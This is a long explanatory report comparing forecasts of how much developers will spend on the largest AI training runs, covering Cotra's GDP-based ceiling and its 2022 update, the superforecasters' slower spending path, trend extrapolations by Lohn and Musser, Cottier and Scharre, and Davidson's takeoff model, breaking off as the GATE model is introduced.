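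Government projects may also be a poor guide to what companies will spend. Taxpayers paid for the bomb and the Moon landings under the pressure of a war and then of a contest with the Soviet Union, and neither project had to earn its money back. A company can't tax, but it can promise investors a return, which could be huge if a transformative model is in prospect. The AI industry's capital expenditure in 2026, at close to 3% of American output, was already several times Apollo's share in its peak year. That spending was spread across many projects, but it shows that private investors will put more than a megaproject's share of the economy into AI as a whole. So 1% can't be a limit on the industry's total spending, though it may still be a reasonable limit on a single training run.

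### National GDP or world output?

One reader of the draft questioned basing the ceiling on a national economy. The reader argued that multinational corporations would probably pay for the training, and that their fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. Using world output instead would double the ceiling two or three times, which the reader counted as four to six extra years of growth at Cotra's pace. The reader also expected the world economy to fragment somewhat, with Alphabet dominant outside China and Baidu dominant within it, but thought the ceiling would still be about four times as high.

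Cotra replied that she had considered using world output, but whenever she did, she wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination would probably remain weaker across the whole world than within something the size of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more reference points, and said she felt quite uncertain about it.

Her reply is reasonable, since the path depends only on the percentage multiplied by the size of the economy, and 1% of American output is about the same amount of money as 0.25% of world output. The reader is really objecting to the amount. If spending doubles every two years, a ceiling four times higher delays the switch to slower growth by 4.4 years, and developers meet the requirements that come after the switch 2.4 years sooner.

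The same reader wondered how a corporation's ability to fund a large project compares with a government's. A company such as Alphabet has no army or welfare system to fund, so it could devote a much larger fraction of its resources to AI, but it has far fewer resources than a country. The reader guessed that these two differences would roughly cancel, still leaving about 1% of GDP.

Cotra then described a method that she thought could improve on precedents. One would estimate the worldwide gain from a transformative model, the share of that gain that the firm training it could keep, and the size of the leading firm over time, then use these to calculate how much a rational firm should invest. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she explained that the worldwide gain follows from her definition of transformative AI, which is AI that makes economic growth ten times faster.

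A rough version of the calculation shows why she might expect a large answer. If growth rises from 3% to 30% a year in a $100 trillion world economy, the extra output in the first year is $27 trillion. A firm that captured 2% of it would take in $540 billion, more than the $406 billion that a run costs when the two-year path reaches the ceiling. But the firm has to commit the money before it knows whether the run will succeed. If the chance of success is one in ten, expected first-year revenue falls to $54 billion, and the case for a run at the ceiling depends on profits in later years and on how long the firm can keep competitors from copying the model. These inputs are all harder to estimate than the cost of Apollo, which is a fair reason to prefer the precedents.

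The reader objected that spending might not be based on expected profit. Someone might pay for transformative AI out of a budget for philanthropy or exploration, much as part of the wealth that Microsoft created has gone to global development, and could then spend more than a rational firm would invest. Cotra agreed that spending might be irrational but guessed that it would more likely be too low than too high. Transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it, and companies might be unable to raise as much capital as that prospect would justify. If she is right, a ceiling based on expected profit would be too high, and spending would instead be limited by how long lenders and shareholders were willing to wait.

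### The 2022 update

Two years later, after the stock market had fallen and technology companies had suffered badly, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely" to her (quoted in Hadshar). Yet she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

Cheaper computing was part of the reason. Cotra had based her 2020 prices on the V100, a chip from 2018, and its successor, the A100, provided two to three times as much computing power per dollar. She had also used rental prices, while big companies pay a half to a third as much. Finally, she had assumed that developers use about a third of a chip's capacity, but they had since reached perhaps half. Together, these corrections mean that each dollar in her path buys 6 to 14 times as much computation as she had assumed, or roughly ten times. Effective compute grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude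 a year before the switch, so the increase equals two to three years of growth.

The weaker start causes a shorter delay than that. If the largest run in 2025 cost $300 million instead of $1 billion and spending still doubled every two years, developers would meet any requirement that falls before the switch 1.3 years later than on the original path. They would reach the ceiling 3.8 years later, in 2046. From then on their spending would match the original path, so there would be no delay.

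Most of the other reasons had nothing to do with money. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) lowered the bar for what would count as transformative. She also thought it more likely that developers could train such a system on short tasks, which give quick feedback and need much less computation than tasks lasting weeks or years. AI had also progressed faster than she expected. She counted possible regulation and the massive investments still required as reasons for longer timelines. Overall, she put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

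The ceiling also matters less to the new median. In 2020 her median was 2050, several years after the switch point, so the economy limited spending growth in the years just before it. The new median of 2040 comes before the switch point. The largest run on her path in that year costs $100 billion, about a quarter of 1% of GDP, and raising the ceiling tenfold would not change the median. The ceiling still affects the later part of her forecast, including the 40% probability that transformative AI arrives after 2050 or never.

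Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters, and spending doesn't seem to be the main reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra was "pretty close" on companies' willingness to spend. It attributes most of her error to algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's data show it improving by about 200% a year.

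## The same model with the superforecasters' slower path

Cotra's model gives much later dates when spending grows slowly. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast events connected with threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts on topics related to existential risk. They discussed the questions in teams and exchanged written arguments. Several questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, so Hadshar and the institute could rerun the model with the superforecasters' numbers.

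### From forecasts to a spending path

Participants forecast how much a developer would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, which Hadshar used as the starting level for 2025. She then calculated that spending would have to double every 8.4 years to get from the 2024 median to the 2050 median. That implies a median of about $300 million for 2050 ($35 million × 2^(26/8.4)). The method doesn't use the 2030 forecasts, so it would hide a burst of growth in the first few years.

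Hadshar inferred the inputs for hardware and algorithms in a similar way. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the key questions.

| Input | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
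| Operations per dollar at the start | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The last two columns come from the ends of the ranges participants gave. The aggressive variant combines high forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress with low forecasts for the price of computation, and the conservative variant does the opposite. Hadshar treats the two variants as a 90% confidence interval around the median. If the errors in the three forecasts are independent, a true 90% interval would be narrower than the gap between the two variants, because all three errors are unlikely to be extreme at once.

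The next table gives the results. The chances are for somebody being able to afford the computation that transformative AI needs.

| Output | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

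The experts' forecasts were usually about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's but mostly led to similar results. The exception was their most aggressive variant, which gave a 51% chance by 2050, higher than Cotra's own inputs gave.

### A path that stays below the ceiling

The superforecasters' path doesn't reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP this century. The ceiling in 2025 is $243 billion, and the kinked-path formula gives

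t* = ln($243 billion ÷ $35 million) / (ln 2 ÷ 8.4 − ln 1.03) ≈ 8.85 / 0.053 ≈ 167 years

The switch would therefore come in about 2192, compared with 2047 on Cotra's path. In 2100 the largest run costs $17 billion, while the ceiling has risen to $2.2 trillion. The aggressive variant reaches the ceiling in about 2135.

The switch comes late partly because spending starts low and partly because it grows slowly. If spending started at Cotra's $1 billion but still doubled every 8.4 years, the switch would not come until about 2129. Doubling every 8.4 years means growing by 8.6% a year, not much faster than the economy's 3%.

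The ceiling therefore does not affect the superforecasters' results. Even a ceiling of 0.01% of GDP, a hundred times lower than Cotra's, would not constrain the median path before 2100. The ceiling does limit the gap between the two paths. Cotra's largest run costs about 2,100 times as much as the superforecasters' when her path reaches the ceiling in 2047. By 2100 it costs only about 130 times as much, because her spending has grown at 3% a year since then while theirs has kept growing at 8.6%.

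### How much of the delay comes from spending

Spending explains only part of the forty-year difference between the medians, since the hardware and algorithm inputs changed too. Hadshar names the doubling time of spending as the largest driver and the halving time of the price of computation as the other main one.

A simplified calculation can separate them. It takes the effective compute a developer could afford in 2050 with Cotra's inputs, which is close to what her median requires, and finds when a developer could afford the same amount with other inputs. Cotra's model also limits the total gain from better algorithms. For the brain analogy with the most weight, the limit is a factor of 1,000, and the calculation assumes that algorithms stop improving once they reach it. If algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years from 2025, they reach this limit in 2050. At the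 superforecasters' rate, they reach it in 2041. Cheaper computation and bigger budgets must make up any shortfall that remains in 2050.

If only the two spending inputs change, the largest run in 2050 costs $275 million instead of $510 billion, a shortfall of 3.27 orders of magnitude. After 2050, cheaper computation adds 0.120 orders of magnitude a year and spending adds 0.036, so making up the shortfall takes 21 years.

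| Inputs taken from the superforecasters | Date when developers can afford the same effective compute |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| Starting level of spending | 2055 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2062 |
| Both spending inputs | 2071 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2064 |
| All inputs | 2088 |

The last date is close to the full model's 2090, so the simplified calculation seems to include most of the factors that matter. Spending alone accounts for 21 of the 38 years of delay.

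The doubling time of spending matters more than the price of computation, as in Hadshar's ranking, if one starts from the superforecasters' inputs and restores Cotra's one at a time. Restoring her doubling time for spending brings the date forward from 2088 to 2061, while restoring her halving time for prices brings it forward only to 2069. The table seems to contradict this ranking because it starts from Cotra's inputs, and from there the price of computation causes a slightly longer delay by itself than the doubling time does. Higher prices cause such a long delay on Cotra's path because spending has already reached the ceiling, and budgets that grow by 3% a year are slow to make up the difference.

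The result also depends heavily on the limit to algorithmic progress. Without it, the superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress would offset most of their slower spending growth, and the calculation with all their inputs would give 2058 instead of 2088. The limit also helps explain why one of Hadshar's checks barely changed the model's results. The superforecasters had forecast progress on one narrow task, recognising images, and Cotra expected progress towards transformative AI to be slower, so Hadshar lengthened their halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7. In the simplified calculation, that change delays reaching the limit only until 2052.

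Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs. A forecaster who thinks it needs far less could accept the superforecasters' spending path and still expect transformative AI very soon, because even a small budget would buy enough computation.

### The same forecasts in a second model

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses how AI performance has improved with scale to estimate the computation needed. Epoch AI's default range for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year, compared with 6.4% to 11% for the superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for the experts.

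The tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithms moved the median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065 for the superforecasters and to 2052 for the experts. The experts started from the same spending level as Epoch AI, $60 million, so their 16-year delay came entirely from slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. Slower spending growth again contributed most to the delay, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress.

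The starting level made very little difference here, but it matters more in Cotra's model. The superforecasters' starting level of $35 million was a little over half of Epoch AI's, but less than 4% of Cotra's.

### What the superforecasters were predicting

The superforecasters did not endorse either model's dates. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that causes world output in one year to exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Their answers were not entirely consistent, since they gave such growth only a 3% chance by 2100, three decades later.

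Because of these low odds, their spending forecasts don't fit Cotra's model well. To date transformative AI, the model requires an estimate of what a company would pay if it had a chance to train a transformative model. Hadshar had only the superforecasters' predictions of what companies would actually pay, and most of the superforecasters thought such a chance unlikely for decades. Someone could believe that the largest run in 2050 will probably cost $300 million and also that a company would pay a thousand times more if transformative AI were within reach.

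Many of the superforecasters started from the cost of recent training runs and multiplied it by a modest factor. They noted that this cost seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, and that Meta and Google were cutting budgets. Recent results from DeepMind suggested that developers didn't have enough text to train much larger language models, so one team expected GPT-4 to be hardly larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. Others thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would hold costs down, or that developers would assemble AI systems from separately trained parts, so each experiment could stay small even if total spending rose.

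Participants with higher forecasts reasoned more like Cotra, from what companies and governments could afford. They cited competition between rich companies, the expected revenue from AI products and a possible national megaproject. One forecast allowed for the possibility of explosive economic growth driven by AI, which would remove any practical limit on spending.

The argument that growth had already stalled is weaker than it looks. One team noted that staying on trend would have required the largest run in 2021 to cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. But that trend, from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, had costs doubling every 3.6 months, so spending could fall far behind it and still double every year. Growth from $4.6 million in 2020 to the superforecasters' $35 million at the end of 2024 would mean doubling about every eighteen months. Their path therefore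 slows sharply around 2024, long before the size of the economy could explain a slowdown.

### Who was closer

Hadshar personally thought that both sides would probably be wrong about the largest run by 2025, but that the superforecasters would be much more wrong. She first wrote this down in early 2023 and later updated it. One estimate put the cost of GPT-4 at about $50 million in 2022, more than the superforecasters had forecast for 2024, though the cost was not public when they made their forecasts. Hadshar noted that her work for the Forecasting Research Institute might bias her, though her judgement went against its forecasters.

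Hadshar's guess for 2025 was $650 million, halfway between Cotra's main and conservative forecasts. The Grok 4 run cost about $500 million, which was closest to Hadshar's guess and more than the superforecasters' median for 2050.

The superforecasters also underestimated what AI systems would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, which covered many subjects besides AI, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. A rule that predicted no change did just as well, so this is only weak evidence for extending trends in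 spending.

Hadshar also thought Cotra's path was somewhat too steep after 2025. She thought a clear opportunity to build a transformative model was the most favourable case for spending, not the typical one. She also considered the 1% ceiling a favourable case, since governments might never organise a project on the scale of Apollo and a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated. So she lengthened the doubling time to three years. With her starting level, spending would reach the ceiling in 2054, seven years later than on Cotra's path. Her inputs still gave a higher chance that developers could afford the necessary computation by 2050 (53%, compared with Cotra's 46%), because she also expected cheaper hardware in 2025 and faster algorithmic progress.

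## Extending the observed trend until it meets the economy

Cotra and the superforecasters used their judgement to estimate how fast spending would grow. Other researchers took the growth rate from past training runs and calculated when the cost of a single run would reach a limit. Three such studies give dates from 2026 to 2047.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI reported that the computation used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long anyone could pay for that growth. They extended the trend and estimated that the largest training run would cost about $450 million in 2021. If the price of computation stayed the same, training one model would cost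 as much as annual US GDP by June 2026.

Cheaper computation hardly changes the date when the cost reaches US GDP. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every four years, that date is November 2026. If it buys twice as much every two years, the date is May 2027. Even at the faster pace, computation per dollar grows 1.41 times a year, so costs still grow 8.2 times a year (11.5 ÷ 1.41). This lowers yearly cost growth from 1.06 orders of magnitude to 0.91, so the cost takes about 17% longer to reach any given level. The published dates fit a climb of about five and a half years without hardware improvement, so the faster pace adds about eleven months.

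*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) describes a 2018 calculation by Ryan Carey, who used almost the same trend. Carey expected training runs to reach $20 billion, his limit for companies, in 2021 or 2022, and $200 billion, his limit for governments, in 2023 or 2024. He found that a sudden breakthrough in chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would postpone reaching these limits by only three or four years.

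If the trend had continued, the supply of chips would have run out before the money. Using shipment figures and market shares, CSET estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, which was probably an overestimate. By December 2025, a single model would need every chip in every data centre for three years, their entire assumed working life. Even if the supply were ten times the estimate, this would happen by December 2026.

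By the end of June 2026, no known training run had cost anything close to US GDP. The largest known run, Grok 4, cost about 1/60,000 of it. US GDP is also about thirty times the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) estimate of this year's worldwide spending on data centres.

Lohn and Musser didn't expect such a run. They suspected the trend had already broken, because a trillion-parameter model outlined by Nvidia researchers would have been a year behind the trend if released in October 2021. They thought growth would "slow rather than end abruptly". GPT-4's cost soon supported their suspicion. At constant prices, the trend required a run costing about $5 billion by the end of 2022, but GPT-4, which finished training that year, cost about $40 million.

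They were less accurate about what would follow, expecting progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in computation. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later found that growth for the largest models seemed to have slowed since the 2010s. But training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a slower but still very rapid trend replaced the earlier trend, which could not continue.

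### A regression on 124 systems

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Ben Cottier, covers a longer period and measures costs in dollars. Cottier collected 124 notable systems published between 2009 and 2022. Developers rarely disclose what they paid, so he estimated each cost from the amount of computation:

cost = training computation ÷ (chip speed per dollar × share of that speed achieved × working life of the chip)

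He assumed that developers achieved 35% of a chip's top speed and replaced their chips after two years. He first took speed per dollar from a trend across 470 graphics chips, in which it doubles about every two and a half years. He then repeated the estimate for 48 systems using the prices of the Nvidia chips that trained them.

A log-linear regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time, and the line's slope is the growth rate. The two slopes were 0.51 and 0.44 orders of magnitude a year. Combining them gave 0.49 (90% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.56), which means cost grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year.

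For the limit, Cottier took Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP at its 2021 value, or $233 billion. His most expensive system was Minerva, a Google language model from mid-2022, at an estimated $3.27 million. The logarithms of these two amounts are 11.37 and 6.51, so the limit falls in

2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2032

with an interval of 2031 to 2036.

Costs grew much more slowly among the most expensive systems. For 25 large-scale systems published since late 2015, they rose by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (0.1 to 0.4), or about 1.6 times. At that rate, the cost of a run would reach $233 billion in 2047, with an interval of 2035 to 2071.

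The two fitted lines can't both continue, because by 2030 the average notable system would cost about $500 million and the average large-scale system only $80 million. The slower line is probably slow in large part because of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017 that cost far more than most systems of its time. An expensive outlier near the start of a series makes later growth look slow, but the same system made growth look fast in OpenAI's series, which ended in 2018, because it came near the end.

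Cottier's best guess was 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062. He reached it in several steps:

1. He combined the two growth rates into one of 0.39, which put a $200 billion run in about 2035.
2. He thought a run of that size by 2035 was more than 10% likely but not more than 50% likely, so his best guess for the growth rate had to be lower.
3. He also gave weight to Cotra's argument for a slowdown after 2025 and to Lohn and Musser's argument that recent growth was unsustainable. He cut the rate to 0.3, and then to 0.2 to defer more strongly to Cotra.
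4. He raised the cost of the largest run at the start of 2025 from $60 million, which the overall trend implied, to $380 million. One reason was that other researchers' estimates for the same systems were several times higher than his.

Cottier said he chose the size of the cuts by intuition. He also used Cotra's view to choose his growth rate, so his date is not independent support for her path, which reaches its ceiling in the 2040s. The interval around his original projection, 2031 to 2036, doesn't include his best guess. It measures how precisely the data determine the slope, and doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the slope will last.

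Cottier's starting level has held up better than his growth rate. Grok 4's cost of $500 million in 2025 is close to his estimate of $380 million, but the 2024 re-estimate by Cottier and colleagues put cost growth at 2.4 times a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. He had already expected growth to exceed 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for a few years at some point, once AI had a clear effect on the economy.

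### A limit for companies

In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, Paul Scharre considers when training will become too expensive for private companies. He starts from an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022. Computation for the largest models had been doubling every 7.0 months and computation per dollar every 2.1 years. This implies that costs had been doubling every 9.7 months (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 13.5 months), or growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

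He assumes that large companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff were good enough. Meta, for example, had capital expenditure of $32 billion in 2022 and spent $36 billion on metaverse research over four years. If spending keeps growing at a constant rate, the cost of the largest training run reaches $20 billion in 2029, or between 2027 and 2032 given the uncertainty in the growth rate. Beyond that, he thinks spending reaches levels that only major governments have been able to afford. He sets no upper limit for governments but considers hundreds of billions of dollars a year possible.

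Scharre doubts that costs would keep doubling at the same rate until they hit a limit, so he also projects a tapered path, on which the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months every year. He calls that number arbitrary, and the projected cost depends heavily on it. The largest run in 2036 costs $30 billion on this path, but $400 billion if the doubling time lengthens by only 0.5 months a year, and $8 billion if it lengthens by 2.5 months a year.

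He then considers what happens if chips also stop improving. Transistors may approach the size of an atom between 2027 and 2035, so in one of his scenarios computation per dollar grows more slowly from 2027 and levels off by 2035. The next table compares constant growth with a scenario that combines tapered spending and this hardware limit. Computation and effective compute are given as multiples of GPT-4's.

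| Projection | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, constant growth | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion | $8 trillion |
| Cost, tapered growth | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| Computation, constant growth | 380 | 13,000 | 500,000 | 17 million |
| Computation, both limits | 100 | 900 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Effective compute, constant growth | 50,000 | 40 million | 25 billion | 18 trillion |
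| Effective compute, both limits | 20,000 | 3 million | 200 million | 10 billion |

Effective compute keeps growing quickly even if spending stops rising. At Scharre's rates, spending adds 0.37 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute, better chips add 0.14 and better algorithms add 0.43. With a flat budget, growth falls from a factor of 8.8 a year to 3.7. If chips also stop improving, algorithms alone provide a factor of 2.7 a year. In the last row of the table, algorithms account for a factor of a million by 2036, and computation for only 10,000.

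The projection therefore depends on the assumption that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Scharre warns that this rate may change. Researchers could speed up progress by putting more effort into algorithms once computation becomes scarce, or progress could slow because it depended on growing computation, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

### Why the dates differ

The table below sorts the main projections by initial cost growth, measured in orders of magnitude a year. The last column shows each date recalculated with the same starting cost ($50 million in mid-2022) and limit ($233 billion), so that only cost growth differs.

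| Projection | Cost growth | Cost measure | Limit | Projected date | Date with common start and limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser, constant prices | 1.06 | One run, at cloud prices | US GDP | June 2026 | 2026.0 |
| Lohn and Musser, computation per dollar doubling every two years | 0.91 | One run, at cloud prices | US GDP | May 2027 | 2026.5 |
| Cottier, all systems | 0.49 | Final run, amortised chip cost | $233 billion | 2032 | 2030.0 |
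| Scharre, constant growth | 0.37 | Final run, from an estimate for GPT-4 | $20 billion | 2029 | 2032.4 |
| Scharre, tapered growth | 0.37, then falling | Final run, from an estimate for GPT-4 | $20 billion | Mid-2030s | 2045.7 |
| Cottier, best guess | 0.2 | Final run, amortised chip cost | $233 billion | 2040 | 2040.8 |
| Cottier, large-scale systems | 0.2 | Final run, amortised chip cost | $233 billion | 2047 | 2040.8 |

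Most of the spread in dates comes from the growth rate. Even with the same starting point and limit, the constant-growth projections span almost fifteen years. Lohn and Musser's limit is more than a thousand times Scharre's, yet their trend reaches its limit three years sooner than Scharre's does. Lennart Heim's 2023 projection, which Scharre also reviews, used the same limit as Lohn and Musser but slower growth, and reached it in the mid-2030s.

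The other choices matter less. At Scharre's constant rate, raising the limit from $20 billion to the whole of US GDP delays the date by about eight years. Changing the starting point from $30 million to $90 million, the two ends of the range for GPT-4, moves the date by little more than a year.

The choice of cost measure can also shift the date by a few years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends the trend in hardware purchases and finds that the leading AI supercomputer would cost $200 billion in June 2030. That is close to Cottier's limit, but his limit applies to amortised cost. If the ratio of amortised cost to hardware purchase cost for GPT-4 still held, a training run on that machine would have an amortised cost of only about $10 billion.

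The estimated growth rate depends on which systems and years a researcher includes. In OpenAI's data for 2012 to 2018, computation doubled every 3.4 months. A later study of 98 models from 2010 to 2022 found a doubling time of about six months, and Scharre's figure of seven months comes from the largest models since 2015. In Cottier's data, costs grew by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year from September 2015, but by 0.58 if the series starts in late October 2017, after the last of the AlphaGo systems.

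### A latest possible date

Nobody can spend more than the economy produces, so an extrapolation can prove that growth at a given rate must end and give the latest date by which it will. Lohn and Musser's argument was sound in this sense, but their date of June 2026 was a loose bound, because growth had probably slowed before they published, more than four years before that date. A lower spending limit, such as $20 billion, gives an earlier date but needs a separate argument that nobody will spend more.

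Such limits can change quickly. Scharre based his on budgets from 2022 and 2023, when tens of billions of dollars a year was a lot for one company to spend. Raising his limit fivefold, to roughly the average capital expenditure of the five largest technology companies in 2025, moves the date by about two years.

Past costs also don't show how much investors would have been willing to pay. Scharre points out that many leading developers could have afforded larger runs than they carried out. They may have lacked chips, good data or engineers who could make tens of thousands of chips work together. CNAS (2026) reports that chip production has since begun to limit how fast AI computing grows. If shortages like these determined how fast costs grew, the fitted trend measures how fast suppliers and engineers could scale up. Investors might then stop paying long before the projected date or continue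 well past it.

Their decision will depend partly on how much revenue AI generates. Cottier recommended studying investment and revenue for this reason, and Scharre noted that AI revenue could let companies spend beyond his limit. Neither included revenue in his projections, so whether a training run makes or loses money doesn't change the next year's projected budget.

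## Models in which AI's success changes both the spending and the economy

If AI earns a lot of money, developers can raise larger budgets. If it also does a large part of the world's work, the economy that limits those budgets will grow faster than 3% a year. Tom Davidson modelled both effects in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how much investment would make people best off in the long run, instead of assuming a spending path.

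### Davidson's wake-up

Davidson extended Cotra's model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He weighted tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. A task counts as automatable only if firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year.

In his model, investment grows at roughly its old pace until companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic value, and faster after that. His best guess is that they wake up when AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, though a footnote gives 3%. He estimates that automating 1% of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year, so at 6% AI could add about $3 trillion a year to world output.

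He splits spending on the largest run into two factors:

training spending = world spending on computing × share of the world's computing power that the run uses

World spending can grow only as fast as manufacturers can make chips. The share can grow faster, because a developer can outbid other users for the same chips, but it soon reaches a limit. The table converts Davidson's continuous growth rates into yearly factors. In the first three rows, the factors before wake-up follow from his projections for 2022 to 2030.

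| Quantity | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on computing | 1.2 | 1.25 | 10% of world output |
| Largest run's share of world computing power | 1.7 until 2030, then none | 2.1 | About 10% |
| Spending on the largest run | 2.1 until 2030, then 1.2 | 2.6, later 1.25 | About 1% of world output |
| Spending on hardware research | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1% or 3% of world output |
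| Spending on software research | 1.22 | 1.28 | A set share of world output |

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls his growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". To estimate growth in world spending on computing, he looked at chip makers' revenue growth, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He based the limit of 10% of output on wages, which are about 60% of output, reasoning that people might pay a comparable amount to rent chips once AI did the work of human brains. He then lowered the figure to allow for AI's other costs and for the chance that running AI would cost less than wages do now.

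His documents are inconsistent in places. The summary gives the limit on hardware research spending as 1% of world output, while the full report gives 3%. The summary also has the largest run's share tripling every year, but the growth rate listed beside that figure would only double the share.

Suppose that wake-up comes in 2030. Davidson expected the largest run to cost about $4 billion by then and to use about 1% of the world's computing power. Spending would grow 2.6-fold a year for about three years, until the largest run cost about $80 billion and used 10% of the world's computing power. After that, spending would grow 1.25-fold a year. If the economy kept growing at 3%, spending would not reach 1% of world output until about 2048. The supply of chips would therefore slow spending growth sharply in 2033, about fifteen years before the size of the economy limited it. Davidson notes that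 his simulations typically reach full automation before training spending reaches its ceiling.

Chip supply has since grown much faster than he assumed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In Davidson's model, world computing power grows only about 1.6 times a year just after wake-up. The comparison somewhat overstates his error because he was estimating how fast total chip production could grow, while AI chip production can also grow by taking factory capacity from other chips.

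### How automation lifts the limit

Davidson's model also lets AI raise economic output. If AI takes over a share x of all tasks, people can move to the remaining ones, which puts 1/(1 − x) times as many people on each. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. That raises output further, but only up to a point, because the economy still needs the tasks that people do. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, output rises by a factor between

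1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating half of them multiplies it by 2 to 8. The full model also includes machines and equipment, which limit output further.

Each extra percentage point of economic growth adds one percentage point to the growth rate of training spending. If the economy speeds up from 3% to 7% a year, the growth rate of training spending rises by four percentage points. The limits rise too, because they are shares of output.

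This effect comes late. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, automation noticeably speeds up progress in chips and algorithms once AI does about 25% of cognitive tasks, but it doesn't do much for spending until about 45%. Davidson's simulations give median doubling times for world output, which convert to these growth rates:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Growth of world output per year |
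|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 170% |

Davidson warns that these rates are too high, because the model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it.

Feedback from early AI systems makes a large difference to his dates. His best-guess scenario takes about 12 years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks with rising human investment alone, and about five once automation is included. He estimates that, compared with Cotra's model, early AI systems bring full automation forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending as a share of output brings it forward by about two. The six years include the effects of faster progress in chips and algorithms as well as a larger economy. Other changes lengthen his timeline, and his median date is 2043. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later rerun of the model with newer evidence, brings full automation forward from around 2040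 to 2030.

Davidson also varied each parameter between a cautious and an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He lists seven parameters as most important. The first is the amount of computation that full automation needs, and the second is how much less computation would be enough to automate 20% of tasks. Most of the others describe how research responds to extra effort and to automation. The list doesn't include the growth rates of spending or the limits on spending.

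Davidson ranked the parameters by their effect on the time between 20% and 100% automation, so a low-ranked parameter could still shift both dates by years. Room for spending growth also matters in his fastest scenarios, where AI goes from 20% to 100% automation in under a year. In most of these, the gap between the computation required for 20% and for 100% automation is small, and the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, so one developer could close the gap by buying more chips.

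Davidson calls his assumptions about investment "hacky". In his model, companies start to invest faster when AI passes a threshold that he chose. The model doesn't calculate whether a company would profit from the next training run.

### Choosing the investment that maximises welfare

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, replaces the threshold with a calculation of costs and benefits. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among several uses:

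output = consumption + AI computing + research on chips and algorithms + other capital

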